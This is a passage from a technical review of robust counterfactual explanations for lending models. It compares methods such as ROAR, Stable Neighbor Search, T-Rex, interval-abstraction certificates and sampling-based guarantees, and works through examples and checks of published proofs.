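Three of the average L∞ prices also lie between 100.05 and 100.88, suspiciously close to the cap of 100 per case that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, puts on the cross-entropy loss. If the experiments used that version of the loss, these prices mean that the worst refit rejected practically everyone with near-certainty. That would show that no method found robust advice, not that robust advice requires a very large change.

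### Cost and validity separately

To see what the price doesn't show, the same paper varied λ and plotted cost against validity, measured as the probability of approval under a given model. It measured validity under four models: the current one, the worst refit for each person, a single worst refit for everyone, and a model trained on later or corrected data.

For logistic regression on small-business loans with α = 0.5, the enumeration method had higher validity than the other methods at every cost under the first three. The enumeration and greedy methods both reached a validity of 1, but no version of ROAR did. Part of ROAR's high cost therefore did not make its explanations more robust.

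The result was less clear for the model trained on later data. The enumeration method was best at high validity, but ROAR with L∞ changes was best at low validity. The paper suggests that the real refit may have moved the weights by much more than α. If so, a counterfactual that is optimal for the worst case within α need not be the best one for the refitted model.

For neural networks, no method reached a validity of 1 against either kind of worst refit, although the enumeration method came much closer than the others. Costs were also higher than for logistic regression. Under the current model and the model trained on later data, the greedy method did slightly better than the enumeration method.

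*Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* also compared the greedy method with ROAR under a model trained on shifted data. The greedy method often reached higher validity at a lower cost, and its cost rose steeply as validity approached 1. The same was true on census income data with more than 250 features, where the cost of high validity was greater than on the smaller datasets.

None of the methods handles yes-or-no or categorical features directly. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* therefore rounds the advice to allowed values afterwards and limits any increase in age to two years. At low cost, this hardly changed the trade-off between cost and validity, but on German credit records it put the highest validity out of reach. The best solution for continuous features may not be the best one when the advice has to be something a person can do.

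### Why ROAR misses the optimum

Both papers attribute poor optimisation to the difficulty of the problem, which they describe as non-convex even for linear models. A non-convex function can have several local minima, and a gradient method may settle in one that isn't the lowest.

With the cross-entropy loss that the experiments use, the problem is convex. For a fixed linear model, the loss is log(1 + e^(−logit)), which is convex in the logit, and the logit is linear in the profile. The loss is therefore convex in the profile for every refit, and so is the maximum loss over refits. The cost is also convex, so the price is convex whichever norm limits the refit, and every local minimum is a global minimum.

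The proof of non-convexity in *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* is a single example with different assumptions. The original model has zero weights, the person has one changeable feature with value 1, α is 0.5, and the loss is squared. The printed formula has two errors. When the feature's absolute value exceeds 1, the refit used as the worst case actually helps the applicant, so the objective drops abruptly there. The formula for the class score also lacks a "1 +" in the denominator. With both errors corrected, the objective is still non-convex, because the squared error of a class score levels off when the score is close to 0. This also makes ordinary recourse non-convex under squared loss, so robustness is not the cause.

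The other paper also uses squared loss in its example, and in its proposition it claims non-convexity only for some choices of loss and starting point. Its optimality proof assumes that the price is a convex, decreasing function of the logit, which makes the whole problem convex for a linear model.

A standard convex solver can therefore find the best robust advice for a linear model in one run, under L1, L2 or L∞ limits. For L1 limits, adding one variable to represent the largest feature replaces the 2d separate searches. The enumeration method took an average of 188 seconds per person on German credit and 668 seconds on small-business loans, compared with 0.3 seconds for ROAR. These long run times come from the enumeration method, since the problem itself is easy to solve.

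If the objective has no local minima other than the global one, ROAR must be stopping short of the minimum or overshooting it. The objective has kinks where the worst-case retrained model switches from one set of weights to another, and where a feature returns to its original value. A gradient method with a fixed step size can jump back and forth across a kink without settling. An experiment in *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* supports this explanation. A version of ROAR received the exact future model, so it had no worst case to guard against, but it still sometimes missed the optimum.

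A small λ probably adds to the extra cost from poor optimisation. In the original loan model with L1 cost, the best advice changes only savings. Far from the boundary, the loss outweighs the cost, so gradient descent raises income as well. Near the solution, the net force pulling income back to its starting value is only λ/4. With λ = 0.01, this is so weak that the search can appear to have converged long before income gets there.

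The L1 results fit this account. ROAR's price was always a larger percentage above the optimum at λ = 0.01 than at λ = 0.1. As λ became very small, ROAR changed every feature, while the two exact methods changed at most one or two more features than at larger λ. Neither paper tests ROAR with a better step-size rule, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain with one.

### Using a guess about the future model

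Even optimal robust advice can require more change than necessary, because it prepares for a refit that may never happen. A lender often knows something about its next model, such as whether it plans to tighten its policy. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* adapts a framework from algorithm design in which an algorithm receives a prediction that may be inaccurate. Here the prediction is a single guess at the future weights, within the permitted limit.

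The paper scores advice by two excess prices, and lower is better for both:

- *Consistency* is the price under the guessed model minus the lowest possible price under that model.
- *Robustness* is the price under the worst refit minus the lowest possible worst-case price. This is a narrower use of the word than elsewhere in the field, and a score of 0 is ideal.

The search then minimises β · robustness + (1 − β) · consistency. At β = 1 the guess has no effect, and at β = 0 the search relies on it entirely. β can be read as the probability of the worst refit, and 1 − β as the probability that the guess is right.

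Suppose the lender can change each loan weight by up to 0.5, and guesses that the weight on savings will rise to 4.5 while the weight on income stays at 3. With L1 cost and λ = 0.1, the two extremes are:

| Advice | Cost | Price if the guess is right | Price under the worst refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the guess: raise savings to £39,500 | 2.95 | 0.32 | 1.38 |
| Ignore the guess: raise savings to £51,500 | 4.15 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

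If the lender trusts its guess, the applicant has to save £12,000 less. This cheaper advice still works if the model does not change, with a logit of 1.8, but under the worst refit the logit is −0.67 and the lender refuses her. If every wrong guess led to the worst refit, the lender would have to be about 91% sure of its guess for trusting it to give the lower expected price.

The paper proves that its algorithm, a generalisation of the greedy search, is optimal for linear models at β = 0 and β = 1. For values in between, the algorithm is a heuristic. With cross-entropy loss, the combined objective is convex for linear models, so a standard solver would find the optimum for those values too.

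The experiments used synthetic data, German credit records and small-business loans, with both logistic regression and neural networks. In every setting, some values of β gave better advice than ROAR on both measures. Increasing α generally increased both excess prices.

A further experiment measured the effect of a wrong guess. The experimenters trained a model on shifted data and treated it as the correct guess. They then created wrong guesses by moving each of its weights by half or all of the distance between the old and the shifted model. With full trust in the guess, the excess price was zero for the correct guess and rose sharply with the error. The excess price became the same for all guesses as β approached 1, in some cases only when β was very close to 1.

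Caution also had a downside, since the excess price rose steadily with β when the guess was correct. When the guess was wrong, the excess price sometimes fell and then rose as β increased, and in some cases a wrong guess gave better results than the correct one at the same β.

The correct guess in these experiments came from data that a lender would not have when giving the advice. As *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* points out, the paper gives no concrete method for producing a reasonable guess. For future work, the paper suggests predicting how people's responses to the current model will change the data on which the lender trains the next one.

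## Does a higher class score make a counterfactual robust in a neural network?

In a linear model, a higher class score means a larger distance from the decision boundary, because the logit changes at the same rate everywhere. In a neural network the rate varies across inputs, so an input with a high score can be very close to one that is refused.

### A narrow peak and a gentle slope

Take again the one-feature network from the section on upper bounds, which approves incomes from £30,000 to £34,000 and from £50,000 up. Suppose that, with income x in units of £10,000, it computes the logit

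−1 + max{0, x − 4} + 20·max{0, x − 2.95} − 40·max{0, x − 3.2} + 20·max{0, x − 3.45}.

The last three terms produce a narrow peak around £32,000. Outside the peak, the logit is −1 up to £40,000 and then rises by 1 for every further £10,000. An applicant who earns £10,000 could receive any of these recommendations:

| Recommended income | Cost | Logit | Class score | Distance to the nearest boundary |
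|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| £32,000 | 2.2 | 4 | 0.98 | £2,000 |
| £33,500 | 2.35 | 1 | 0.73 | £500 |
| £60,000 | 5 | 1 | 0.73 | £10,000 |

The last two rows have the same class score, but one is twenty times as far from a refusal as the other. Going from £32,000 to £33,500 raises the cost but lowers both the score and the distance to the nearest boundary, because a second boundary lies just beyond the first.

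Which recommendation remains valid after a refit depends on how the refit changes the curve. If it lowers the whole curve by 2, the applicant at £32,000 still has a logit of 2, but the one at £60,000 falls to −1 and the lender refuses them. If it moves the curve £3,000 to the right, the logit at £32,000 drops from 4 to −1, while the logit at £60,000 only drops from 1 to 0.7. In a linear model these two kinds of change are equivalent, since lowering the constant shifts the boundary sideways. A refit can also change only part of the curve. If a few unusual training records caused the peak, dropping them may remove it and leave the rest of the curve unchanged.

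A sideways shift changes the logit by at most the size of the shift times the steepest slope nearby, called the local Lipschitz constant. This constant is 20 at the peak and 1 at £60,000.

### More distance from one boundary, less from another

In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) prove a result about networks with a single hidden layer. Their first theorem is that, given a point and two pieces of the decision boundary, there is a second point that is at least as far from the first piece as the original point is, but lies exactly on the other piece.

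The proof takes two steps. Suppose a network approves people whose income and savings are both at least £20,000, and the original counterfactual is (2.5, 2.5) in units of £10,000, which clears each boundary by 0.5. The first step moves it slightly away from the income boundary, to (2.6, 2.5). The second moves it straight onto the savings boundary, to (2.6, 2). For an applicant who started at (1, 2.5), the original counterfactual is 1.5 away and the final one is about 1.68 away, yet the final one has no margin.

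The second step leaves the distance to the income boundary unchanged only because the two boundaries meet at a right angle. The proof in the appendix assumes this, but the theorem in the main text doesn't state it. At other angles, dropping onto the second boundary can bring the point back towards the income boundary, so the first step has to be longer. If the lines perpendicular to the two boundaries are 60° apart and the point is 1 unit from the second boundary, the first step must be at least 0.67. A step that long may take the point out of the region where the two boundaries apply.

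Black and colleagues conclude that cost is a universally good guide to robustness only in linear models. Even there, it is reliable only for changes in the same direction, as the income-only advice in the loan example showed. Jiang and colleagues cite the paper for the claim that higher class scores alone may not be enough for robustness in complex models. The peak at £32,000 shows that this claim is right, but the paper's theorem is about distance rather than scores.

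Black and colleagues also measured how often the problem occurs, because an existence theorem can't show this. They trained a base network on each of six datasets, generated counterfactuals with five methods, and tested them on 100 networks retrained from new random seeds and 100 retrained without one record. In linear regressions, cost explained 17% of the variance in failure rate on HELOC, a set of home-equity credit applications, and between 1% and 6% on the other five datasets.

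On HELOC, one method's counterfactuals had an average cost of 0.45 and failed on 34% of the new seeds, while another method's had an average cost of 0.32 and failed on 11%.

The regression does not show that extra margin is useless, because it pools methods that search in different directions, some of them badly. On German credit, the method meant to minimise L2 distance returned counterfactuals with an average L2 cost of 4.49, while a simple gradient search found some at 1.02. The two failed about equally often, 56% and 61% of the time. Much of the cost in the data is therefore wasted, which would weaken the correlation even if extra cost in the right direction greatly improved robustness.

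### What a low Lipschitz constant contributes

The second theorem of Black and colleagues covers a network whose last layer is retrained while the rest stays frozen. Let w be the weights of the last layer, and let Δ be the most they can change in L2 length. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the layers below. The theorem looks at the average gradient of the class score around the counterfactual, because in a ReLU network the gradient is perpendicular to a nearby piece of boundary or to its extension. If the average gradient changes little, the nearby boundary can't tilt much. The theorem limits the change to

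K · [s(1 − s) · ‖w − λw′‖ + C], with C = ½‖w‖ + ¼Δ,

where s is the class score at the counterfactual, w′ the new weights and λ a ratio that compares the steepness of the class score before and after.

The theorem supports looking for counterfactuals with a low Lipschitz constant but not ones with a high score, though Black and colleagues read it as support for both because s(1 − s) shrinks as s approaches 1. The class score never changes by more than ¼ per unit of logit, so the old average gradient is at most ¼K‖w‖ long and the new one at most ¼K(‖w‖ + Δ). The two gradients can't differ by more than the sum of these lengths, which is K·C. The published bound adds a term to K·C, so it is never tighter than that bound, which ignores the score. The published bound also stays above zero when the weights do not change.

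Black and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly bound failures. When only the last layer is retrained, a direct bound is easy to derive because the network is a linear model of the last hidden layer's output h(x). As in the loan model, a counterfactual x′ survives every weight change of length at most Δ if and only if its logit is at least Δ times the length of h(x′). If h changes by at most K per unit of distance on the line from the zero input to x′, the length of h(x′) is at most the length of h(0) plus K times the length of x′. A low Lipschitz constant therefore limits how far retraining can lower the logit, which reduces the logit that the counterfactual needs.

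### Stable Neighbor Search

Black and colleagues' Stable Neighbor Search starts from a counterfactual found by another method and searches within a fixed L2 distance for a point with a high class score and a low Lipschitz constant. The neighbourhood it examines is the straight line from the zero input to the candidate.

Optimising the Lipschitz constant directly would require second derivatives of the network, which are expensive. Black and colleagues replace it in several steps, and end up maximising the average class score along the line:

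∫₀¹ score(t · x′) dt.

The reasoning is that a candidate has a high average if the score rises early and then stays flat. The Lipschitz constant no longer appears, and Black and colleagues drop the separate term for the score at the candidate itself as redundant.

The score term is not always redundant. In the one-feature network, the objective is the average score over all incomes from zero to the recommended one. This average rises while the score at the recommended income is above it. It is 0.27 at £30,000, 0.31 at £32,000 and 0.34 at £34,000. A gradient search that starts at £30,000 therefore passes the peak score and stops at £34,000, on the second boundary. If the score term were kept, the search would stop at the peak.

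Despite this, applying the method to the minimum-L2 counterfactuals cut their failure rate under new random seeds from 61% to zero on HELOC, from 56% to 6% on German credit and from 77% to 13% on brain recordings of seizures. It had the lowest failure rate on every dataset except the seizure data, where a method that stays close to the training data failed 11% of the time at a higher cost.

On HELOC, the average L2 cost rose from 0.11 to 1.71, mostly because Black and colleagues allowed the method a radius of about 1.68. The method has no penalty for distance, so it tends to move as far as the radius allows. On fetal heart-rate recordings, the radius was 0.16 and the cost rose by 0.15. We can therefore learn little from these increases about how much distance robustness requires.

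### Requiring high scores all around

A more direct remedy is to check the scores of the points around a counterfactual as well. Dutta and colleagues developed such a measure for tree ensembles. They draw K points from a Gaussian distribution centred on the counterfactual, compute the model's class score at each, and define

stability = mean score − standard deviation of the scores.

The mean is high only if the neighbours score well too. The standard deviation of the scores penalises regions where very high and very low scores lie side by side. With features scaled from 0 to 1, they used 1,000 points and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

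The RobX algorithm takes a counterfactual from any other method and accepts it if its stability reaches a threshold τ. Otherwise, RobX finds nearby real people whom the model approves and whose profiles reach τ, and moves the counterfactual towards each of them in small steps until it also reaches τ. It returns the result closest to the applicant.

Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, adapt the measure to networks. The version they use in practice averages, over the sampled points xᵢ,

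score(xᵢ) − |score(x′) − score(xᵢ)|.

A neighbour that scores higher than the counterfactual contributes the counterfactual's own score. A neighbour that scores lower contributes that score minus twice the gap between the two. The result can never exceed the counterfactual's class score, so the test is a score threshold with an added penalty for lower-scoring neighbours.

With noise of £5,000, both measures reverse the ranking by class score in the one-feature network:

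| Recommended income | Class score | Mean score nearby | Dutta and colleagues | Hamman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £32,000 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| £60,000 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The result depends on the size of the noise. With noise of £500, nearly all the sampled points stay on the peak, and both measures are about 0.92 for £32,000 and about 0.72 for £60,000. The test detects a nearby boundary only if the noise reaches it, so the noise has to be about as large as the shifts that retraining might cause.

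Hamman and colleagues use their measure in a method called T-Rex, which moves a counterfactual uphill on stability until it reaches a threshold. They tested it on 50 networks retrained from new random seeds. The table gives the average L2 cost and the share of counterfactuals that stayed valid:

| Data | Minimum cost | T-Rex | Stable Neighbor Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 0.11 (13.5%) | 0.29 (98.5%) | 0.31 (97.9%) |
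| German credit | 0.48 (26.6%) | 1.20 (99.2%) | 1.44 (99.9%) |
| Fetal heart-rate recordings | 0.08 (19.7%) | 0.42 (100%) | 1.07 (100%) |

The paper describes T-Rex as improving robustness "without significantly increasing the cost". That is fair compared with other robust methods, but T-Rex counterfactuals have 2.5 to 5.3 times the cost of the minimum-cost counterfactual. On HELOC, Stable Neighbor Search has a cost of 0.31 here and 1.71 in the experiments of Black and colleagues, with almost the same validity. The networks differ, but the gap is consistent with its cost depending heavily on how far the experimenters let it search.

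### The theorems behind the stability measures

Dutta and colleagues prove a guarantee for real people's profiles that pass the stability test. They assume that the average score after retraining is higher than the stability, and that the score after retraining has a standard deviation of at most V at points in the dataset. The probability that a refit invalidates the counterfactual is then at most

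V² / (V² + (τ − 0.5)²).

For V = 0.1 and τ = 0.8, this is 10%. It comes from the same Chebyshev-type inequality that gave κ²/(1 + κ²) for linear models. The proof depends mainly on the first assumption, since it would hold for any quantity that lies below the average future score. If the class score met that condition, the theorem would also apply to a plain score threshold, so it is not evidence that stability is the better measure.

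Hamman and colleagues derive their guarantee from a description of how retraining behaves. They object to bounded parameter change because a network's weights can change a lot while its decisions stay the same. Swapping two hidden neurons, for example, alters many weights but leaves the network's output untouched. Their alternative, *naturally-occurring model change*, allows any change in the weights and treats the retrained network as random, under three conditions:

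1. At every input, the average score over possible retrained networks equals the original score.
2. Every retrained network's score has a Lipschitz constant of at most γ.
3. The variance of the retrained score is small wherever real data lie.

They exclude targeted changes because, for any counterfactual, there is a similar model that differs from the original only around that point and does not assign it the desired class.

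Their exact stability measure subtracts a penalty for distance:

R = average over the sampled points of [score(xᵢ) − γ · ‖x′ − xᵢ‖].

The proof has two steps. A retrained network's score at x′ can't be lower than its score at a neighbour by more than γ times the distance between them, so it is at least the average of the neighbours' new scores minus the average penalty. The neighbours' new scores should in turn average about the same as their old ones. The theorem concludes that the new score at x′ is at least R − ε with probability at least

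1 − exp(−kε² / (8(γₘ + γ)²σ²)),

where k is the number of samples, σ the standard deviation of the noise and γₘ the original network's Lipschitz constant. If R − ε is at least 0.5, the counterfactual probably survives.

With k = 1,000, σ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and both constants equal to 1, the formula puts the chance of failure below one in a trillion. This figure covers only random error in sampling neighbours. The uncertainty about retraining lies in a separate assumption that no retrained network's average score over the neighbourhood differs from the original's by ε/2 or more. Drawing more samples does not make that assumption more likely to hold.

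*Robust Algorithmic Recourse Under Model Multiplicity With Probabilistic Guarantees* (Hamman, Noorani and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a limit α on the average variance of retrained scores in the neighbourhood. This multiplies the guaranteed probability by 1 − α/ε², which doesn't improve with k. If retrained scores typically have a standard deviation of 0.05, α is 0.0025, and for ε = 0.1 the guaranteed probability is at most 75%.

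The Lipschitz penalty is a bigger practical obstacle. With 40 features, as in HELOC, and σ = 0.1, the average distance to a sampled point is about 0.63. Scores can't exceed 1, so R can exceed 0.5 only if γ is below 0.8. The minimum-cost counterfactuals on HELOC were on average 0.11 away from the applicants. If even one refused applicant has a score of 0.4 and a counterfactual at that distance, the score rises by more than 0.9 per unit between them, so γ must be above 0.9. The exact measure therefore probably can't certify any counterfactual for these networks if γ has to hold everywhere.

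The peak alone makes γ 5 in the one-feature network, so with noise of £5,000 the penalty is 2 even for the safe recommendation of £60,000. Using the slope near £60,000, which is at most 0.25, instead gives a stability of 0.62. Hamman and colleagues argue that such local constants can replace the global one because most sampled points lie close to the counterfactual.

The constant is also hard to estimate. The 2024 paper proves that the number of samples needed for a precise estimate can grow exponentially with the number of features. With 40 features between −1 and 1, σ = 0.1, a tolerated error of 0.1 and second derivatives of up to 10, the lower bound is about 10³² samples. The practical version therefore replaces the penalty with observed score differences, and Hamman and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks the theoretical guarantee.

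### When retrained networks do not average out to the original

The first condition of naturally-occurring model change is so strong that a high class score is sufficient by itself. If the retrained scores at a point average 0.98 and none can exceed 1, at most 4% of them can be below 0.5. For any network, however steep, the probability of failure is at most 2 · (1 − score). The condition also rules out the refit that removes the peak at £32,000, because the average retrained network would have to keep the peak, but failures like that are the reason for looking at the neighbourhood.

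The condition can't hold in general for the retraining that the experiments use. When a lender retrains on the same data from a new random seed, the distribution of possible new networks doesn't depend on the original network, so their average score at a given point is a fixed number. If two seeds produce networks that give that point different scores, the average can match at most one of them.

A counterfactual search makes the mismatch worse, because it picks points that this particular network happens to put in the target class. The minimum-cost results fit this explanation. Those counterfactuals should have scores close to 0.5, so about half would survive retraining if the retrained scores were spread evenly around that value, but only 13.5% to 26.6% did.

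Xu and Wu (2024), in *Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, also find the first condition too strict and inconvenient to verify. They assume instead that the typical difference between old and new scores, averaged over the population, is at most δ. Their guarantee has the same form as the earlier one, but subtracts a further amount of at least δ · κ, where κ measures how concentrated the sampled neighbourhood is compared with the population. If the neighbourhood spreads evenly over the 1% of people closest to the counterfactual, κ is 10. With δ = 0.05, the guarantee then subtracts at least a further 0.5, and no counterfactual can pass.

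A wider neighbourhood lowers κ but raises the Lipschitz penalty. The difficulty arises because a small average change across the population can include a large change in one part of it.

### What a high score is still worth

A high class score is useful evidence of robustness, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The £60,000 recommendation has a score of 0.73 and is safe against slips of up to £10,000, while the £32,000 recommendation has a score of 0.98 but is fragile.

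Dutta and colleagues tested how far a plain score threshold goes. They trained tree ensembles on half of the training data, generated counterfactuals with an ordinary method but required a higher score than 0.5, and checked them against ensembles trained on the other half. These are L2 results:

| Data | Requirement | Cost | Still valid | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Score above 0.5 | 0.17 | 33.0% | 0.63 |
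| HELOC | Score above 0.75 | 0.44 | 99.9% | 0.09 |
| HELOC | RobX | 0.55 | 99.9% | 0.84 |
| German credit | Score above 0.5 | 0.24 | 65.3% | 0.93 |
| German credit | Score above 0.8 | 0.41 | 92.1% | 0.75 |
| German credit | Score above 0.99 | 1.05 | 98.5% | −0.33 |
| German credit | RobX | 1.05 | 100% | 1.0 |

Realism is an average that runs from −1, if every counterfactual is an outlier compared with the training data, to 1, if none is. On HELOC, the score threshold matched RobX's validity at a lower cost, but its counterfactuals were less realistic because the search reached high scores by recommending profiles unlike those of real people. Very high thresholds also slowed the search down, and sometimes it found no counterfactual.

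These are tree ensembles, whose scores change in jumps, while a network's scores change continuously, so the figures do not apply directly to networks. They still show that the right threshold varies between datasets. A score of 0.75 was enough for 99.9% validity on HELOC, while 0.8 left about 8% of the counterfactuals on German credit invalid. A lender that relies on scores has to choose the threshold by retraining its own model several times and counting how many counterfactuals remain valid.

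## What guarantees exist for neural networks, and how much distance do they demand?

A lender that retrains its network a few times and counts the counterfactuals that remain valid learns only about the networks it trained. Certificates offer broader guarantees about future networks. Depending on the type, a certificate may cover every network whose weights stay within a range, a stated share of those networks, a stated share of retrained models, or every final layer that fits the training data almost as well as the current one. All of these certificates require a margin, which usually puts the counterfactual farther from the original input.

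### When every weight stays within a range

Jiang, Leofante and colleagues extend a technique they introduced in 2023 in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024). They assume that no weight or constant in the network changes by more than α, and replace each one with the interval of values it could take. Passing a counterfactual through this *interval abstraction* gives an interval of possible logits. If the lower end is at least 0, every network within these limits approves the counterfactual.

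In a small example network, two hidden units compute max{0, x₁ − x₂} and max{0, x₁ + x₂ − 2}, and the logit is the sum of their outputs minus 1. Both units output 0 for an applicant at (1, 1), so the logit is −1. At the counterfactual (2, 1), both units output 1 and the logit is 1.

Suppose that every weight and constant can move by 0.05, including the first unit's constant, which is currently 0. The lowest possible logit at (2, 1) takes three steps:

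1. The first unit's output can fall to 0.95 · 2 − 1.05 · 1 − 0.05 = 0.8.
2. The second unit's output can fall to 0.95 · 2 + 0.95 · 1 − 2.05 = 0.8.
3. The logit can then fall to 0.95 · 0.8 + 0.95 · 0.8 − 1.05 = 0.47.

The counterfactual is robust to these changes. If everything can move by 0.1, both hidden outputs can fall to 0.6 and the logit to −0.02, so the counterfactual fails the test. It stays robust up to a change of about 0.098.

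A larger α pushes the cheapest robust counterfactual outward at an increasing rate:

| Largest change, α | Cheapest robust counterfactual | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.5, 1) | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | (1.74, 1) | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | (2.01, 1) | 1.01 |
| 0.2 | (2.69, 1) | 1.69 |

The required distance grows increasingly fast with α because uncertainty accumulates through the layers. Each unit of x₁ adds 2 to the current logit but only 2(1 − α)² to the worst-case logit, which is 1.62 for α = 0.1 and 1.28 for α = 0.2.

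Without hidden layers, the calculation reduces to the norm penalty for linear models:

worst-case logit = logit(x′) − α · (‖x′‖₁ + 1).

The L1 length of the profile appears because each weight can change separately, and the 1 comes from the constant. Jiang and colleagues give an example with the logit x₂ − x₁ and no constant. A person at (0.7, 0.5) can reach the boundary by raising x₂ to 0.7, but with α = 0.1 the penalty there is 0.14, so the advice isn't robust. Jiang and colleagues instead raise x₂ to 0.86, which increases the cost from 0.2 to 0.36. Lowering x₁ to 0.41 would also be robust and would cost only 0.29, because lowering a feature also lowers the penalty.

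The interval abstraction test can reject a robust counterfactual if the limit applies to the total change in the weights. The loan counterfactual (2.43, 2.90) has a logit of 1.89 and stays valid under every weight change with an L2 length of 0.5. The test fails it because the interval abstraction lets both weights fall by the full 0.5, which lowers the logit by 2.67.

In deeper networks, simple interval arithmetic can also give the same hidden unit inconsistent values, low for one later unit and high for another. Jiang and colleagues avoid this with a mixed-integer program, an exact search over the units' on-or-off states in which each unit has a single value. As printed, their constraints are correct only if no feature is negative, which is true in their experiments because they scale the features from 0 to 1.

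With more than two classes, the test requires the lowest possible score of the desired class to be at least the highest possible score of every other class. This can be stricter than necessary, because the two extremes may require different weights in the shared layers.

### Finding a certified counterfactual

The simplest algorithm generates a counterfactual with an existing method, applies the test, and tries again with a larger allowed distance if the test fails. It can reach its limit on attempts before it finds a robust counterfactual, even if one exists.

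The second algorithm, RNCE (robust nearest-neighbour counterfactual explanations), finds the nearest person in the training data whose profile passes the test. It can then move from that profile towards the applicant in small steps, as long as each new profile still passes. RNCE always returns a certified counterfactual if at least one person in the training data with the desired class passes.

Someone still has to choose α. Jiang and colleagues propose two ways:

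- Update the network on some new data and measure how far its weights move. They used 10% of a held-out half of the data.
- Retrain the network several times, then use the smallest α for which all the resulting counterfactuals survive on a validation set.

The validation method gave much smaller values. The table shows the average normalised L1 cost for networks with two hidden layers. The first cost column comes from a mixed-integer search for the lowest-cost counterfactual, and the other two come from the same search combined with the robustness test.

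| Data | No guarantee | α from validation | α from measured updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.051 |
| COMPAS reoffending | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.096 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| HELOC | 0.014 | 0.031 | 0.049 |

The guarantee multiplies the distance by 1.4 to 2.3 for the smaller α and by 2 to 5.7 for the larger one. Between 22% and 63% of the counterfactuals without a guarantee survived actual retraining, compared with at least 99.8% of those certified for the smaller α. The larger α therefore improved survival very little on these datasets.

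The guarantee doesn't explain all of this success, because retraining often changes weights by more than α. In *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024) certified counterfactuals for weight changes of 0.02 to 0.11 on four datasets, then retrained on twice as much data. The largest weight changes were 0.07 to 1.28, well outside the certified range in every case, yet all the certified counterfactuals remained valid. Evidently, most large weight changes do not push the logit in the worst direction. Kostrzewa and Zięba also conclude that guarantees for bounded parameter changes provide little information.

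### Why exact checking does not scale

Marzari and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide exactly whether the permitted set contains both a network that approves a given profile and one that refuses it. A "yes" answer is easy to confirm by running the profile through those two networks.

Deciding whether a permitted weight change could flip a network's decision is NP-hard, which can be proved by reduction from 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each of which offers three alternatives. The proof constructs a network with a fixed input and encodes the assignment in certain weights, which can vary within their permitted ranges. One part of the network checks that the chosen weights represent clear true-or-false values, and another checks the conditions. The output reaches the approval threshold only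 if both checks succeed. A polynomial-time algorithm that worked for every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

The result concerns the hardest cases. With one hidden layer and a separate range for each weight, the three-step calculation above is exact and fast because no hidden unit feeds more than one later unit, so the difficulty begins with deeper networks. Jiang and colleagues used two hidden layers with 6 to 20 units each, and their wrapped search took between 1 and 37 seconds to produce counterfactuals for 20 people. RNCE took up to 11 minutes with the larger α because it had to test many training records.

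### A certificate from 1,378 samples

Marzari and colleagues replace the exact check with random sampling. They draw networks from the permitted range and test the counterfactual on each. If it is valid for every sampled network, they conclude that it is valid for at least a fraction R of the whole range.

The reasoning takes one line. If fewer than a fraction R of the networks approved the counterfactual, the probability that n random draws all approved it would be less than Rⁿ. For R = 0.995 and n = 1,378, this probability is about 0.001. So if all 1,378 networks approve, the lender can be 99.9% confident that at least 99.5% of the networks in the range do. (The paper says that the remaining share is at most 0.05, a misprint for 0.005.)

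The number of samples doesn't depend on the size or architecture of the network. Each sample requires only a random change to the weights and one pass through the network, so 1,378 samples take little compute.

Ignoring rare failures can reduce the distance considerably. In the two-unit network, (2, 1) fails the exact test for changes of up to 0.1. But a network drawn uniformly from this range has less than a one in a hundred trillion chance of rejecting that point, because rejection requires all nine weights and constants to be close to their worst values at once. The nearest counterfactual that 99.5% of these networks accept is at a distance of about 0.75, compared with 1.01 for one that all of them accept.

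Passing the sampling test takes a little more distance than that. A counterfactual that is valid for exactly 99.5% of networks would pass only once in a thousand attempts, because at least one of the 1,378 sampled networks would almost certainly reject it. An even chance of passing requires a distance of about 0.8.

In tests with the same search procedure, replacing the worst-case check with sampling reduced the average L1 distance by 10% to 64%. All the counterfactuals remained valid after retraining on three of the four datasets, and 94% did on the fourth.

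There are two qualifications to the guarantee:

- The 99.5% is a share of the permitted range, and retraining does not draw networks uniformly from it. If the lender tightens its policy, many weights may move together in a direction that random sampling almost never produces.
- The 99.9% applies to one test of one fixed counterfactual. The algorithm APΔS, which looks for the largest change a counterfactual can withstand, doubles the size of the change until a sample fails and then narrows the answer down by halving. Finding a limit near 0.1 takes about 20 tests. The chance that at least one of them passes wrongly can therefore be as high as 2%.

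Marzari and colleagues also show that this guarantee and Hamman and colleagues' guarantee for naturally-occurring model change cover different sets of networks. Naturally-occurring change sets no limit on the weights, so it can lie outside any fixed range. Random changes within a fixed range can shift the average output, which naturally-occurring change does not allow. In their experiments, random changes of 0.05 to 0.3 shifted the output at counterfactuals by an average of 0.008 to 0.207.

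### What 32 retrained models can certify

*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) presents BetaRCE, a method that works for any kind of classifier and samples retrained models instead of altered weights. The lender first specifies what may change, such as the random seed, the sample of training data or the architecture. The guarantee concerns the probability that a model retrained in this way approves the counterfactual.

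The lender trains k such models and estimates this probability with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. The distribution's two parameters both start at 0.5. Each approval adds 1 to the first, and each refusal adds 1 to the second. The counterfactual passes if the 5th percentile of the resulting distribution is at least the target probability.

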